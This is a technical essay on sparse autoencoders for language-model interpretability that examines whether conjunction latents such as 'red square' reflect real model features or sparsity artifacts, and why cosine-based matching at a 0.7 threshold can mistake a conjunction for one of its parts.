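# Do conjunction latents in sparse autoencoders recur across seeds, dictionary sizes and architectures, and what does recurrence prove?

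## What is a conjunction latent, and what would make it genuine?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into pieces a person can interpret. Each piece is a *latent*, a unit that fires on some inputs and not others. People name latents after the inputs that activate them. Many names describe a single property, such as "punctuation mark", but some combine several. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an "Einstein" latent that decomposes into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. A latent that fires when two or more simpler properties occur together is a *conjunction latent*, and the simpler properties are its *parts*. A conjunction latent may correspond to something the model represents,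 or it may be a by-product of how the autoencoder was built, and it looks much the same in either case.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model's state at a given token is a list of numbers called the *activation vector*. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer model in which this vector had 512 entries, one per neuron. Single neurons were hard for people to interpret. For example, one responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

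Researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations instead. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the usual assumption as

$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

where $x$ is the activation, each $v_i$ is a unit vector standing for one property, and $a_i$ is the strength with which that property is present. Most of the $a_i$ are zero on any one input. If the directions lie nearly at right angles to each other, the inner product of $x$ with $v_i$ gives back roughly $a_i$.

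The vector may represent more properties than it has entries, which is called *superposition*. A space of several hundred dimensions has only several hundred directions exactly at right angles to each other, but it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. *Toy models of superposition*, a study of small networks trained on synthetic data, showed that these networks represent extra properties when each one is rare, though the properties then interfere with each other somewhat. Whether large language models do the same is less certain than the idea's popularity suggests. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats superposition as a hypothesis and describes the idea that properties are directions as an approximation that holds in some settings.

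A *feature* is a property that the model itself represents, which researchers hope an SAE will recover. A *latent* is a unit that the SAE has learned. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) distinguishes the two explicitly, but much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume that a latent corresponds to a feature when that is the question at issue.

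### The autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation $x$ into a list of latent activations $f(x)$, and a decoder, which turns that list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each latent has one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, its encoder vector, which determines when it fires. It also has one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to how strongly it fires. The latents together form a *dictionary*, whose size is the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the same 512 neurons.

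Training minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many latents at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The average number of latents active per input is called *L0*.

Designs differ mainly in how they keep L0 low, and Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, set out four ways of doing it:

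- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and charges for the sum of the remaining activations, which silences weak latents but also shrinks the strong ones.
- TopK keeps the *k* largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, *k* per input on average, so that one input can use a single latent and another more than eighty.
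- JumpReLU, which *Jumping Ahead* (2024) introduced, gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalises the number of latents that clear it.

None of these losses depends on what the model goes on to do with $x$. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) point out in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the model, while sparsity is a proxy for interpretability. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because a latent's downstream effects play no part in training and so can be used afterwards to check the latent.

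### Six latents or nine

Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example they credit to Smith's post *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. In the example, a network represents three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle). A dictionary can cover the coloured shapes with six part latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, or with nine conjunction latents, one for each pairing.

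Suppose the model represents three colours and three shapes by adding a colour direction to a shape direction, so that a red square gives the activation $c_{\text{red}} + s_{\text{square}}$. In a dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, "red" and "square" both fire and their decoder directions sum to this activation. In a dictionary with nine, one for each combination, a single "red square" latent fires, and its decoder direction is already that sum. Both dictionaries reconstruct every coloured shape perfectly, provided that colour and shape keep a fixed relative strength, because a single latent cannot scale them separately. The nine-latent dictionary has one active latent per input instead of two, so a sparsity penalty favours it.

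In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) call this feature composition and stress that it can happen even when the parts are functionally independent in the model. A latent could then fire on every red square and nothing else, and have a perfectly accurate label, even if the model had only separate features for "red" and "square".

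Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and call a true feature composed. The post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* reported that SAEs learned composed features from synthetic data. A commenter worked through the mathematics of the first dataset, and the author agreed that the supposedly composed directions were its true features. Calling "red" a part and "red square" a compound is therefore a claim about the model, which holds by stipulation in the colour and shape example but has to be shown in a real model.

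### Co-occurrence, interaction and use

"The model has a red-square feature" can mean several things, and discussions of conjunction latents often run them together.

A red-square latent may mean only that red and square often occur together in the data, which we can establish by counting, without examining the model. They need not occur together more often than chance, since in the example nine conjunction latents will still reconstruct the data when colours and shapes are paired at random. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) both point out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. A dictionary trained on such data could show one latent whether the model had one feature or two.

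A stronger claim concerns the activation itself: when red and square occur together, it contains something that neither contributes alone. Write $\bar{x}_{ij}$ for the average activation on inputs with colour $i$ and shape $j$. One can always split it as

$$\bar{x}_{ij} = \mu + c_i + s_j + r_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all nine pairings, $c_i$ is the shift that goes with the colour, $s_j$ is the shift that goes with the shape, and $r_{ij}$ is whatever remains. That remainder is the *interaction component*. (Statisticians will recognise a two-way analysis of variance, applied to vectors.) If $r_{ij}$ is zero for every pairing, the layer holds colour and shape side by side and nothing more.

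*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) reports a measurement of this kind on a three-by-three grid, with two "timer" variables, one for language and one for topic, in place of colour and shape. Interaction made up 10.1% of the variance among the nine averages, with a range of 5.2% to 16.8%. Synthetic data built to be exactly additive gave 5.2% because of sampling noise, and shuffled labels gave about 50%. Pure noise should produce half because four of the eight independent ways in which nine averages can differ count as interaction. On held-out documents, the additive model explained 81.0% of the variance, and a model that stored all nine averages separately explained 78.2%. There may be some interaction in those activations, but on average modelling it did not improve prediction.

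*Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how language models represent words, describes an interaction that is harder to dismiss. It is between lexical item and class, and it grows with depth. To check whether differences in the preceding context could produce this interaction by themselves, the study predicted it linearly from that context. The prediction accounted for only a small part of the interaction at the deepest layer in all six models tested. At shallower layers the share was larger, up to 0.44 in some of the models.

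There are also general reasons to expect interactions. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Starbucks", whose meaning is not the sum of "star" and "coffee". An ordinary SAE decoder can only add, so the SAE must either give Starbucks its own latent or confuse it with any text that mentions both a star and coffee. PolySAE adds decoder terms that depend on the product of two or three latents' activations. The learned strengths of these interaction terms hardly correlate with how often the latents fire together (r = 0.06, against 0.82 for the covariance of latents in an ordinary SAE). This is decent evidence that interaction and co-occurrence are different quantities. It is weaker evidence about how much interaction the models contain, because reconstruction error stayed about the same, and we might expect it to fall noticeably if the product terms captured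 much that an ordinary SAE misses.

Wattenberg and Viégas give another reason, which applies directly to colours and shapes. A scene with a red square and a blue circle has the same four parts as a scene with a red circle and a blue square, so a plain sum of the parts is the same for both. A model that distinguishes the scenes must do more than add the parts, but it need not use a conjunction. One mechanism they discuss passes each object through its own matrix before adding, $r = Ax + By$, which keeps the objects distinct while colour and shape still add up within each one. So the fact that a model binds colours to shapes doesn't show whether it has a "red square" component.

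The strongest claim is that later computation uses the interaction component. That component can be present in the activations without being used. Layer normalisation, for instance, rescales a vector by a number that depends on the whole vector, which is enough to stop contributions from adding exactly. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe their statistics, from features of the model, which its own computations use. In the discussion under the post, a commenter objects that one could see that a space factors into separate parts without looking at later layers. The reply is that compositional structure in the activations does not show that the model uses it. This applies to the six-latent dictionary as much as to the nine-latent one.

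Only interventions can show whether the model uses a conjunction latent. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something causally relevant to a concept as well as predictive of it. But the decoder direction of a "red square" latent contains the red direction and the square direction, so adding it to the activation will make the model behave as if the input contained something red and something square, even when the remainder $r_{ij}$ is zero. A test of the conjunction therefore has to change the remainder while keeping the red and square components fixed.

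A *genuine conjunction* is one for which the model has an interaction component that its later computation uses, regardless of how often the parts occur together. The definition applies to each layer separately. Suppose red and square each contribute 1 when present in a first layer, and a neuron in the next layer computes $\text{ReLU}(\text{red} + \text{square} - 1)$, which is positive only when both are present. The first layer is additive and contains no genuine conjunction, although the model builds one from it in the next layer. The label of a "red square" latent trained on the first layer would describe the next layer's neuron better than the first layer itself.

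### What each view predicts, and what hangs on it

If a "red square" latent is genuine, part of its decoder direction should lie outside the span of the "red" and "square" directions. A dictionary that has latents only for "red" and "square" should miss this interaction component and so make the same systematic error on every red square. Removing the component alone should change how the model handles red squares but not red circles. Dictionaries of quite different sizes and designs should also represent the component in some form, possibly as a separate latent that fires alongside "red" and "square" rather than replacing them.

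If the latent is a product of training, its decoder direction should be close to a weighted sum of its parts, and it should appear or disappear as the dictionary's size and sparsity change. Peng and colleagues propose a version of this view, in which representations consist of atomic features and small dictionaries merge correlated atoms into "molecules" that larger ones split. Under either view, the same conjunction latent could recur when someone retrains the SAE from a different random start, because the data and the loss would be the same, and so would whatever pressure produced the latent.

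The difference matters to anyone who reads a latent's label as a report of what the model represents. No single latent in the nine-latent dictionary means "red". Someone who searches it for "red" finds three narrower latents and may conclude that the model has no general notion of the colour, even though the model may compute with exactly that notion. The same risk arises on a larger scale in a proposal to make AI systems safe by listing all of a model's features and checking each one. In the post, Smith doubts that this is a good strategy if models do not consist of such features.

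Bolik and colleagues tested whether adding "yellow" to a prompt leaves the latents for "shovel" active and adds some for the colour. Many readers of latent labels would expect this, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Wide enough SAEs behaved this way on synthetic data with known features. But on 200 series of real phrases, each adding up to five adjectives to a noun, the set of active latents changed much more than people would say the concept had. This could be because the model represents a yellow shovel as more than yellow plus shovel, or because the SAE replaced its separate latents for the two with a conjunction latent even though the model represents them separately.

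## Why would an SAE join features that the model keeps apart?

An SAE may join features because its sparsity penalty favours using fewer latents at once, as with the coloured shapes. *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (Till, 2024) makes this argument for the L1 penalty. A small numerical example shows how much joining features lowers the penalty, and what the drawbacks are.

### What a conjunction latent saves

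Let $c$ and $s$ be perpendicular unit vectors for one colour and one shape, and let the activation be $x = c + s$. Two part latents, one for $c$ and one for $s$, reconstruct $x$ exactly if each fires at strength 1. A single conjunction latent with the unit decoder direction $(c+s)/\sqrt{2}$ also reconstructs $x$ exactly if it fires at strength $\sqrt{2}$.

| | Part latents | Conjunction latent |
|---|---|---|
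| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Latents needed for *m* colours and *n* shapes | *m* + *n* | *m* × *n* |

The L1 comparison only makes sense if all decoder directions have the same length. Otherwise an SAE could lower its L1 without changing its reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. The reductions in L0 and L1 grow with the number of parts. For *k* parts of equal strength, one latent cuts L0 from *k* to 1 and L1 from *k* to $\sqrt{k}$. TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty to reduce, but a conjunction latent still frees one of the *k* places for another latent that can lower the error.

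Joining features can require a wider dictionary. Ten colours and ten shapes take 20 part latents or 100 conjunction latents. But two colours and two shapes take four latents either way, and if one part is present in every combination, conjunctions take fewer latents than parts. Peng and colleagues give the example of "pet", which is present whenever "dog" or "cat" is. Three part latents would cover the family, but if the dictionary has room for only two, the best choice is one latent for pet-and-dog and another for pet-and-cat, which leaves no latent that fires on pets in general.

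Conjunctions also compete with rare features for latents. In Till's example, a model has two common features and one rare one, and the SAE has three latents. The SAE may use the third latent for the combination of the common features and leave out the rare feature. Suppose all strengths are 1 and the penalty weight λ is 0.1. Adding a "red square" latent to a dictionary that already has "red" and "square" lowers the loss by about 0.056 each time a red square occurs. Adding a latent for a missing feature lowers it by about 0.90 each time that feature occurs. The conjunction therefore lowers the total loss more if red squares are more than about sixteen times as common as the missing feature, which is not an extreme ratio for words and topics.

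This doesn't stop by itself at any width. A commenter under Till's post pointed out that, with unlimited width and data, an SAE could give every possible input its own latent and get perfect reconstruction with an L0 of one. Till doubted that a one-layer encoder could keep all those latents from firing on neighbouring inputs. The commenter also thought that splitting features too finely was less bad than splitting them too little.

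### What weakens the incentive

The example assumed that colour and shape always have the same strength. Suppose instead that $x = a\,c + b\,s$, where the strengths $a$ and $b$ vary. The best the conjunction latent can do is to fire at $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves a squared error of

$$a^2 + b^2 - \frac{(a+b)^2}{2} = \frac{(a-b)^2}{2}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, this error averages 1/12. The squared length of $x$ averages 2/3, so the latent fails to reconstruct one eighth of it, but the average L1 falls from 1 to 0.71. After accounting for how the penalty shrinks activations, the latent lowers the total loss only when λ is above roughly 0.4. An SAE could reduce the error by adding latents for other proportions of red to square, as Till expects, but this would use even more width.

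Peng and colleagues prove a similar general result for features whose strengths vary richly, meaning that the activations sharing a given set of features don't all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. Under this condition, no other well-behaved dictionary that reconstructs every activation exactly can have a lower maximum number of active latents. A dictionary with fewer latents in total must, on some input, use at least twice as many at once. Fixed strengths break the condition because all red squares then lie on a single line. The theorem doesn't cover dictionaries that accept some error, as all real ones do. Its result also concerns the number of active latents rather than the sum of their activations, so an L1 penalty may still favour a different dictionary.

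Parts that occur alone also need latents of their own. If the input is red and has no shape, the "red square" latent can reconstruct only half of the input's squared length. Peng and colleagues compare this to someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree without a sidewalk, this person would need a second word, "nosidewalk", and would use two words instead of just "tree".

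An SAE can get round this by learning the parts and the conjunctions together, which takes 15 latents for three colours and three shapes. But it saves nothing unless the part latents stay silent when the conjunction latent fires. Till notes that the encoder needs negative weights for this. With strengths fixed at 1, the following works for one colour and one shape:

$$f_{\text{red}} = \text{ReLU}(\text{red} - \text{square}), \qquad f_{\text{square}} = \text{ReLU}(\text{square} - \text{red}), \qquad f_{\text{both}} = \sqrt{2}\;\text{ReLU}(\text{red} + \text{square} - 1)$$

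On a red input without a square, only the "red" latent fires, and on a red square, only the conjunction latent does. But this arrangement is fragile. If red has strength 0.5 and square 0.4, the "red" latent fires at 0.1 and the other two don't fire, so the SAE reconstructs almost none of the input. Conjunction latents should therefore be most common where the parts usually occur together in steady proportions. We would have to measure how often this happens in a language model, since it doesn't follow from the argument about sparsity.

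### A toy experiment and the dispute over it

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested Till's argument in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, using data whose features they had chosen themselves. The lead author later accepted the objection that the "composed" directions in one dataset were its true features, but that objection doesn't apply equally to all of the experiment.

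Anders and colleagues first trained a small network to compress four inputs, which can be read as two colours and two shapes, into two numbers and then recover them. Each example contained one colour and one shape, with all four pairings equally likely and strengths between 0 and 1. The network stored the colours as opposite directions along one line and the shapes as opposite directions along a perpendicular line. They then trained SAEs on the two numbers, using an L1 penalty. A latent for a single colour or shape would point along one of the two lines, while a latent for a conjunction would point along a diagonal.

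In one dataset, colour and shape always had the same strength. All five SAEs trained on it with the same settings strongly favoured the diagonals, and only one learned any of the parts.

In another dataset, where the strengths were independent, the SAEs learned the diagonals more cleanly across nearly the whole grid of learning rates and penalty weights, even though independence should have weakened the incentive. A few runs with a high learning rate and a low penalty learned the parts, but other runs with the same settings reached a lower loss with diagonals. Till had proposed an extra penalty on similarity between decoder directions as a remedy, but it either made no difference or caused some of the directions to collapse onto each other. The four diagonals are exactly as far apart as the four part directions, so such a penalty does not favor the parts.

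In the last dataset, three quarters of the examples contained only one part. The best SAEs found the parts more often than before, but not reliably. Anders and colleagues saw no clear trend with learning rate or penalty weight.

A commenter objected that the diagonals were the principal directions of the first two datasets, so the SAEs were right to find them. When the features have equal strengths, every data point lies on a diagonal, and diagonal latents need a total activation of $\sqrt{2}A$, while part latents need $2A$. The lead author accepted this for the first dataset and wrote that the comment made sense of a result on the second that had been surprising at the time. The lead author added that sets of mutually exclusive features were probably not the best way to study the problem. Another commenter argued that the two numbers given to the SAE contain no information about which directions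 the experimenters had in mind. The lead author replied that learning some other set of directions would still be a problem in a language model.

The L1 penalty picks out the diagonals, but an analysis of variance would not, because both datasets vary by the same amount in every direction of the plane when all four pairings are equally likely. "Principal directions" is therefore not quite the right description. For a point in the second dataset with colour strength $a$ and shape strength $b$, part latents need a total activation of $a + b$, which averages 1. Diagonal latents reconstruct the point just as exactly with a total of $\sqrt{2}\max(a,b)$, which averages 0.94. Two latents fire in either case, so the diagonals do not reduce L0.

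This also makes the diagonal latents poor examples of conjunction latents. When a red square is more red than square, the "red circle" latent also fires and makes up the difference. This works only because the network stores "circle" as the opposite of "square". In a model with enough dimensions to give each shape its own direction, unequal strengths would leave the error calculated above.

By the same arithmetic, the loss favours part latents instead in the dataset where most examples have one part, if the network stores the parts in the same way. Part latents then need an average total of 0.63 and diagonal latents need 0.77, so an SAE that learned diagonals there had failed to find the better solution. Till suspected a similar failure in the first experiment, where many runs fell short of the best available loss, and suggested that SAEs this small may get stuck. The lead author reported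 that larger dictionaries seemed to get stuck less often. I take the experiment as weak evidence about language models.

 It does show, however, that an SAE can end up with combined latents that its own loss disfavours.

### Blends from too few latents or too low an L0

Features can also get mixed because the dictionary is short of latents. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this *hedging*. In one of their toy cases there are two features at right angles, both of strength 1, and an SAE with a single latent. Feature 2 occurs only together with feature 1, on a fifth of the inputs that contain feature 1. Ideally the latent would represent feature 1 and ignore feature 2. But suppose that its decoder direction also includes an amount $\varepsilon$ of feature 2. If the latent fires at strength 1, the average squared error on inputs with feature 1 is

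$$0.8\,\varepsilon^2 + 0.2\,(1-\varepsilon)^2$$

This is lowest at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, where it is 0.16 instead of 0.20. The SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained mixed in about a quarter as much of feature 2 as of feature 1. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because the added component doesn't make the latent fire any more often.

The mixing depends on how the features are correlated. When they were independent, the latent represented feature 1 alone. When feature 2 was merely more likely when feature 1 was present, the latent mixed them under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one. When feature 2 was less likely when feature 1 was present, the latent included a negative amount of feature 2, whatever the penalty. Giving the SAE a second latent stopped the mixing in both of these correlated cases.

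To look for hedging in a real model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, and continued training. The old latents should then lose any pieces of features that the new latents now represented. The researchers therefore measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. The old directions moved much more in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, and still moved somewhat at 65,536. In one case a new latent fired on stylesheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most was for the HTML attribute "rel", which mainly links to stylesheets. The trend with width is more convincing than the movement that remains at 65,536, because random directions are an easy baseline to beat. Unlike the new latents, they mostly don't point where real activations vary.

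A dictionary with plenty of latents can still blend features if too few latents may fire at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built data from five features, two of which were active on average, and made one feature positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four each mixed in some of that one feature, even though training had started from the correct solution. When the correlations were negative, those latents mixed in a negative amount of it.

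A larger dataset had 50 features, with an average of 11 active at a time. With L0 held at 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the true features had 4.88. Anyone who followed the usual practice of comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore reject the correct dictionary. Setting L0 too high also mixed features but left many latents intact, whereas setting it too low affected every latent.

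Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for one middle layer of Gemma-2-2b is about 200 to 250, and they find that most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Their estimate is indirect, based on how strongly decoder directions overlap with arbitrary activations, but it roughly agrees with the L0 at which single latents, or small groups of them, work best as classifiers. If the estimate is about right, many latents that people now study blend features to some degree.

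These blends differ from the conjunctions that an SAE forms when it has spare width. A "red" latent with some "square" mixed in still fires on red things that are not square, while a "red square" latent fires only when both are present. Blends reduce reconstruction error and fade as the dictionary grows, whereas conjunctions reduce the number or total strength of active latents and usually need extra width. Widening a dictionary could therefore both remove blends and add conjunctions. Lowering L0 probably encourages both, and Peng and colleagues also trace combined latents to a shortage of either width or L0.

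Conjunctions are more like *feature absorption*, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. The specific latent's decoder direction then contains the general feature as well as its own. The encoder arrangement is the same as for "red" and "red square", but here one feature implies the other. Chanin and colleagues attribute absorption to the sparsity penalty and find that it gets worse as the SAE gets wider, the opposite of hedging.

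In practice these effects probably occur together. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on synthetic data generated from 16,384 features, with correlations and hierarchies among them. Every activation was a plain sum of feature directions, which fits the assumption behind SAEs, but none of the five SAE designs they tried recovered the features perfectly.

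### When the model does the joining

All of this assumes that the model keeps colour and shape apart. Wattenberg and Viégas also predict that SAEs will find large numbers of conjunction latents, but because the model itself may combine its features. One mechanism they consider multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of another and compresses the resulting table back into an ordinary vector, $r = \pi(xy^{T})$. If $x$ and $y$ are each sums of a few out of $m$ feature vectors $v_i$, then $r$ is a sum of pair vectors drawn from the $m^2$ possible vectors $\pi(v_i v_j^{T})$. "Red square" would then have its own direction, which is not in general the sum of a red direction and a square direction, and an SAE latent for it would describe the model correctly. Some of these latents would be missing, because a combination such as "inspiring architecture" may be too rare for an SAE to learn.

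Later papers sometimes confuse Till's argument with the one by Wattenberg and Viégas. Martin-Linares and Ling, for example, cite Wattenberg and Viégas for the claim that sparsity leads an SAE to learn "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle". That is Till's argument, and the one by Wattenberg and Viégas doesn't involve the sparsity penalty.

The dictionaries in *Towards Monosemanticity* had no general latent for English prepositions, but had one for prepositions in scientific contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. They also had separate latents for "the" in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing. Till thinks the SAE creates such combinations, while Wattenberg and Viégas suggest they may reflect how the model composes features. Wattenberg and Viégas report mixed evidence that real networks multiply features in this way, including a largely negative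 result for the image model CLIP.

Till proposed a test of whether the latent for "the" in mathematical prose is only a product of the SAE's training. If it is, its direction should be roughly a weighted sum of the directions for "the" and for mathematical prose.

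## How can one tell that two dictionaries contain the same latent?

Till's test needs only one dictionary, but testing whether a "red square" latent recurs requires at least two. The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so we can't match them by position. We need one rule for choosing a latent's counterpart in the other dictionary and another for deciding whether the counterpart is close enough. Most published rules compare only the latents' weights, which takes little compute because it requires no text. These rules are unreliable for conjunctions, and at the most common threshold "red square" counts as a match for "red".

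### Matching by direction

The simplest rule looks for the nearest decoder direction. Let $d_i$ be the decoder direction of latent $i$ in the first dictionary and $d'_j$ that of latent $j$ in the second, both scaled to length one. Their inner product is then the cosine of the angle between them, and the best match for latent $i$ scores

$$m_i = \max_j \; d_i \cdot d'_j$$

The average of $m_i$ over all latents is the *mean maximum cosine similarity*. Researchers usually say that an individual latent $i$ recurs if $m_i$ is at least 0.7. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) takes this threshold from Leask and colleagues, who also used it to combine SAEs of different sizes. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes it from Gerasimov and colleagues. With many dictionaries, one can also estimate how often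 a latent recurs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their seed, and they call a latent stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs.

Several latents can have the same nearest neighbour. If one dictionary contains "red square", "red circle" and "red triangle" and the other contains only "red", all three may match that one latent. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, prevents this by pairing the latents one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible:

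$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

Here $\pi$ assigns each latent its own partner, even if nothing in the other dictionary resembles it, so this method needs a threshold too. In practice the two methods mostly agree. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the first with the second, the sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, also found little difference.

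Paulo and Belrose add a stricter requirement. They run the Hungarian algorithm separately on the decoder directions and the encoder vectors, and count a latent as shared only if both runs give it the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. This can greatly change the result. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one setup, 48% of latents had a decoder neighbour above 0.7, but fewer than 2% met the stricter requirement.

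Even the stricter rule ignores the encoder's bias, which matters for conjunctions. Without the $-1$, the conjunction latent $\text{ReLU}(\text{red} + \text{square} - 1)$ would fire on anything that is red or square. The two versions can have identical encoder vectors and decoder directions, so comparing directions cannot distinguish "red and square" from "red or square".

### One score for a whole dictionary

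Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a single score for the agreement between two dictionaries of $n$ latents, the *pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient*, or PW-MCC:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(D, D') = \frac{1}{n} \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)} \right|$$

Despite its name, PW-MCC averages cosines between decoder directions, not correlations between activations. It uses the absolute value of each cosine, so opposite directions count as the same, which is questionable for SAEs whose latents can only have positive activations. The toy network of Anders and colleagues stored its two colours as opposite directions, and PW-MCC would count the latent for one colour as a match for the latent for the other.

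Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency between runs as routinely as reconstruction and sparsity. Their main argument is that if the latents change with every run, someone has to relabel them each time, and results that depend on particular latents are hard to replicate. Methods that steer a model or remove one latent from it also rely on the latent being well defined. In an earlier version of the paper, *Position* (2025), they argue that even if an SAE offers only a useful decomposition and not the true one, that decomposition is more valuable if it is stable.

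Song and colleagues support the score with synthetic data and a theorem by Hillar and Sommer. The theorem gives conditions under which two dictionaries that reconstruct the same data with $k$ active latents must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents. One condition is a suitable set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples, where $n$ is the number of latents. Their first experiment had $n = 16$ true features with $k = 3$ active at a time, so this would be 940,800 examples. They used 50,000, and TopK SAEs still reached an average cosine of 0.97 with the true features, against 0.63 for SAEs with an L1 penalty. PW-MCC closely tracked agreement with the true features during training.

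Agreement between runs (PW-MCC) tracked agreement with the true features less closely when the dictionary had more or fewer latents than there were features. With 160 latents for 80 features, agreement with the true features was 0.95 but agreement between runs was only 0.77, because several latents could represent the same feature and runs differed in how they did so. With 80 latents for 800 features, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60. Song and colleagues conclude that PW-MCC is a practical lower bound on agreement with the true features.

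When SAEs learn conjunctions, their latents can match perfectly across runs without matching the true features. Suppose we train SAEs with nine latents, one active at a time, on data that combine one of three colours with one of three shapes, always at equal strength. The data lie along nine lines, so, ignoring the decoder bias, every run that reconstructs them perfectly must learn the same nine conjunction latents. PW-MCC is then 1, but the best one-to-one match with the six true parts has an average cosine of only 0.71. The synthetic experiments could not have shown this because the strengths of their features were independent, which makes conjunction latents a poor way to reconstruct the data.

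On a real model, Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs scored highest of the seven designs tested. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each design its highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to a typical one. It is also an average over latents whose similarity varied widely with how often they fired. Matched latents that fired on at most 2.4 of every million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51, while the most frequent averaged 0.96. A conjunction can't occur more often than its parts, so its latent will usually be among the less consistent ones.

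Song and colleagues also had a language model write an explanation for each latent and rate from 1 to 10 how similar the explanations of matched latents were. Ratings rose from 1.7 for pairs with the lowest cosines to 8.3 for pairs with the highest. But the highest group covers cosines from 0.58 to 1, so it would include pairs such as "red" and "red square" as well as exact duplicates. Its high rating therefore doesn't show that a cosine of about 0.7 is enough to call two latents the same. Song and colleagues also warn that consistent latents can still give a plausible but false account of the model.

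### Why a threshold of 0.7 fails for conjunctions

Suppose that all parts have directions at right angles to each other, and that each conjunction latent's decoder direction is the sum of its parts with equal weights, scaled to length one. If one latent has $m$ parts, another has $n$, and they share $k$ of them, the cosine between them is

$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{mn}}$$

The table gives some examples, with the correlation between the latents' firing when colour, shape and size are independent and each value has probability 1/3.

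| Pair of latents | Cosine | Match at 0.7? | Correlation of firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "red" and "red square" | 0.707 | yes | 0.50 |
| "red" and "large red square" | 0.577 | no | 0.28 |
| "red square" and "large red square" | 0.816 | yes | 0.55 |
| "red square" and "red triangle" | 0.500 | no | −0.13 |

"Red square" therefore passes as a match for one of its own parts. "Large red square" has no match in a dictionary of single parts, but it does match "red square" in a dictionary that has that latent. The error matters when the second dictionary has "red" and "square" but no "red square", because the test should then report that the conjunction did not recur. If the second dictionary does have "red square", that latent will be the nearest neighbour and the match will be correct. If we compare the six-latent dictionary of colours and shapes with the nine-latent dictionary of conjunctions,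 every latent in each finds a match in the other, although they have no latent in common. One-to-one matching still pairs six of the nine conjunctions with a colour or a shape.

Comparing encoder vectors doesn't necessarily help. If "red square" computes $\text{ReLU}(\text{red} + \text{square} - 1)$ and "red" measures redness, their encoder vectors also have a cosine of 0.707.

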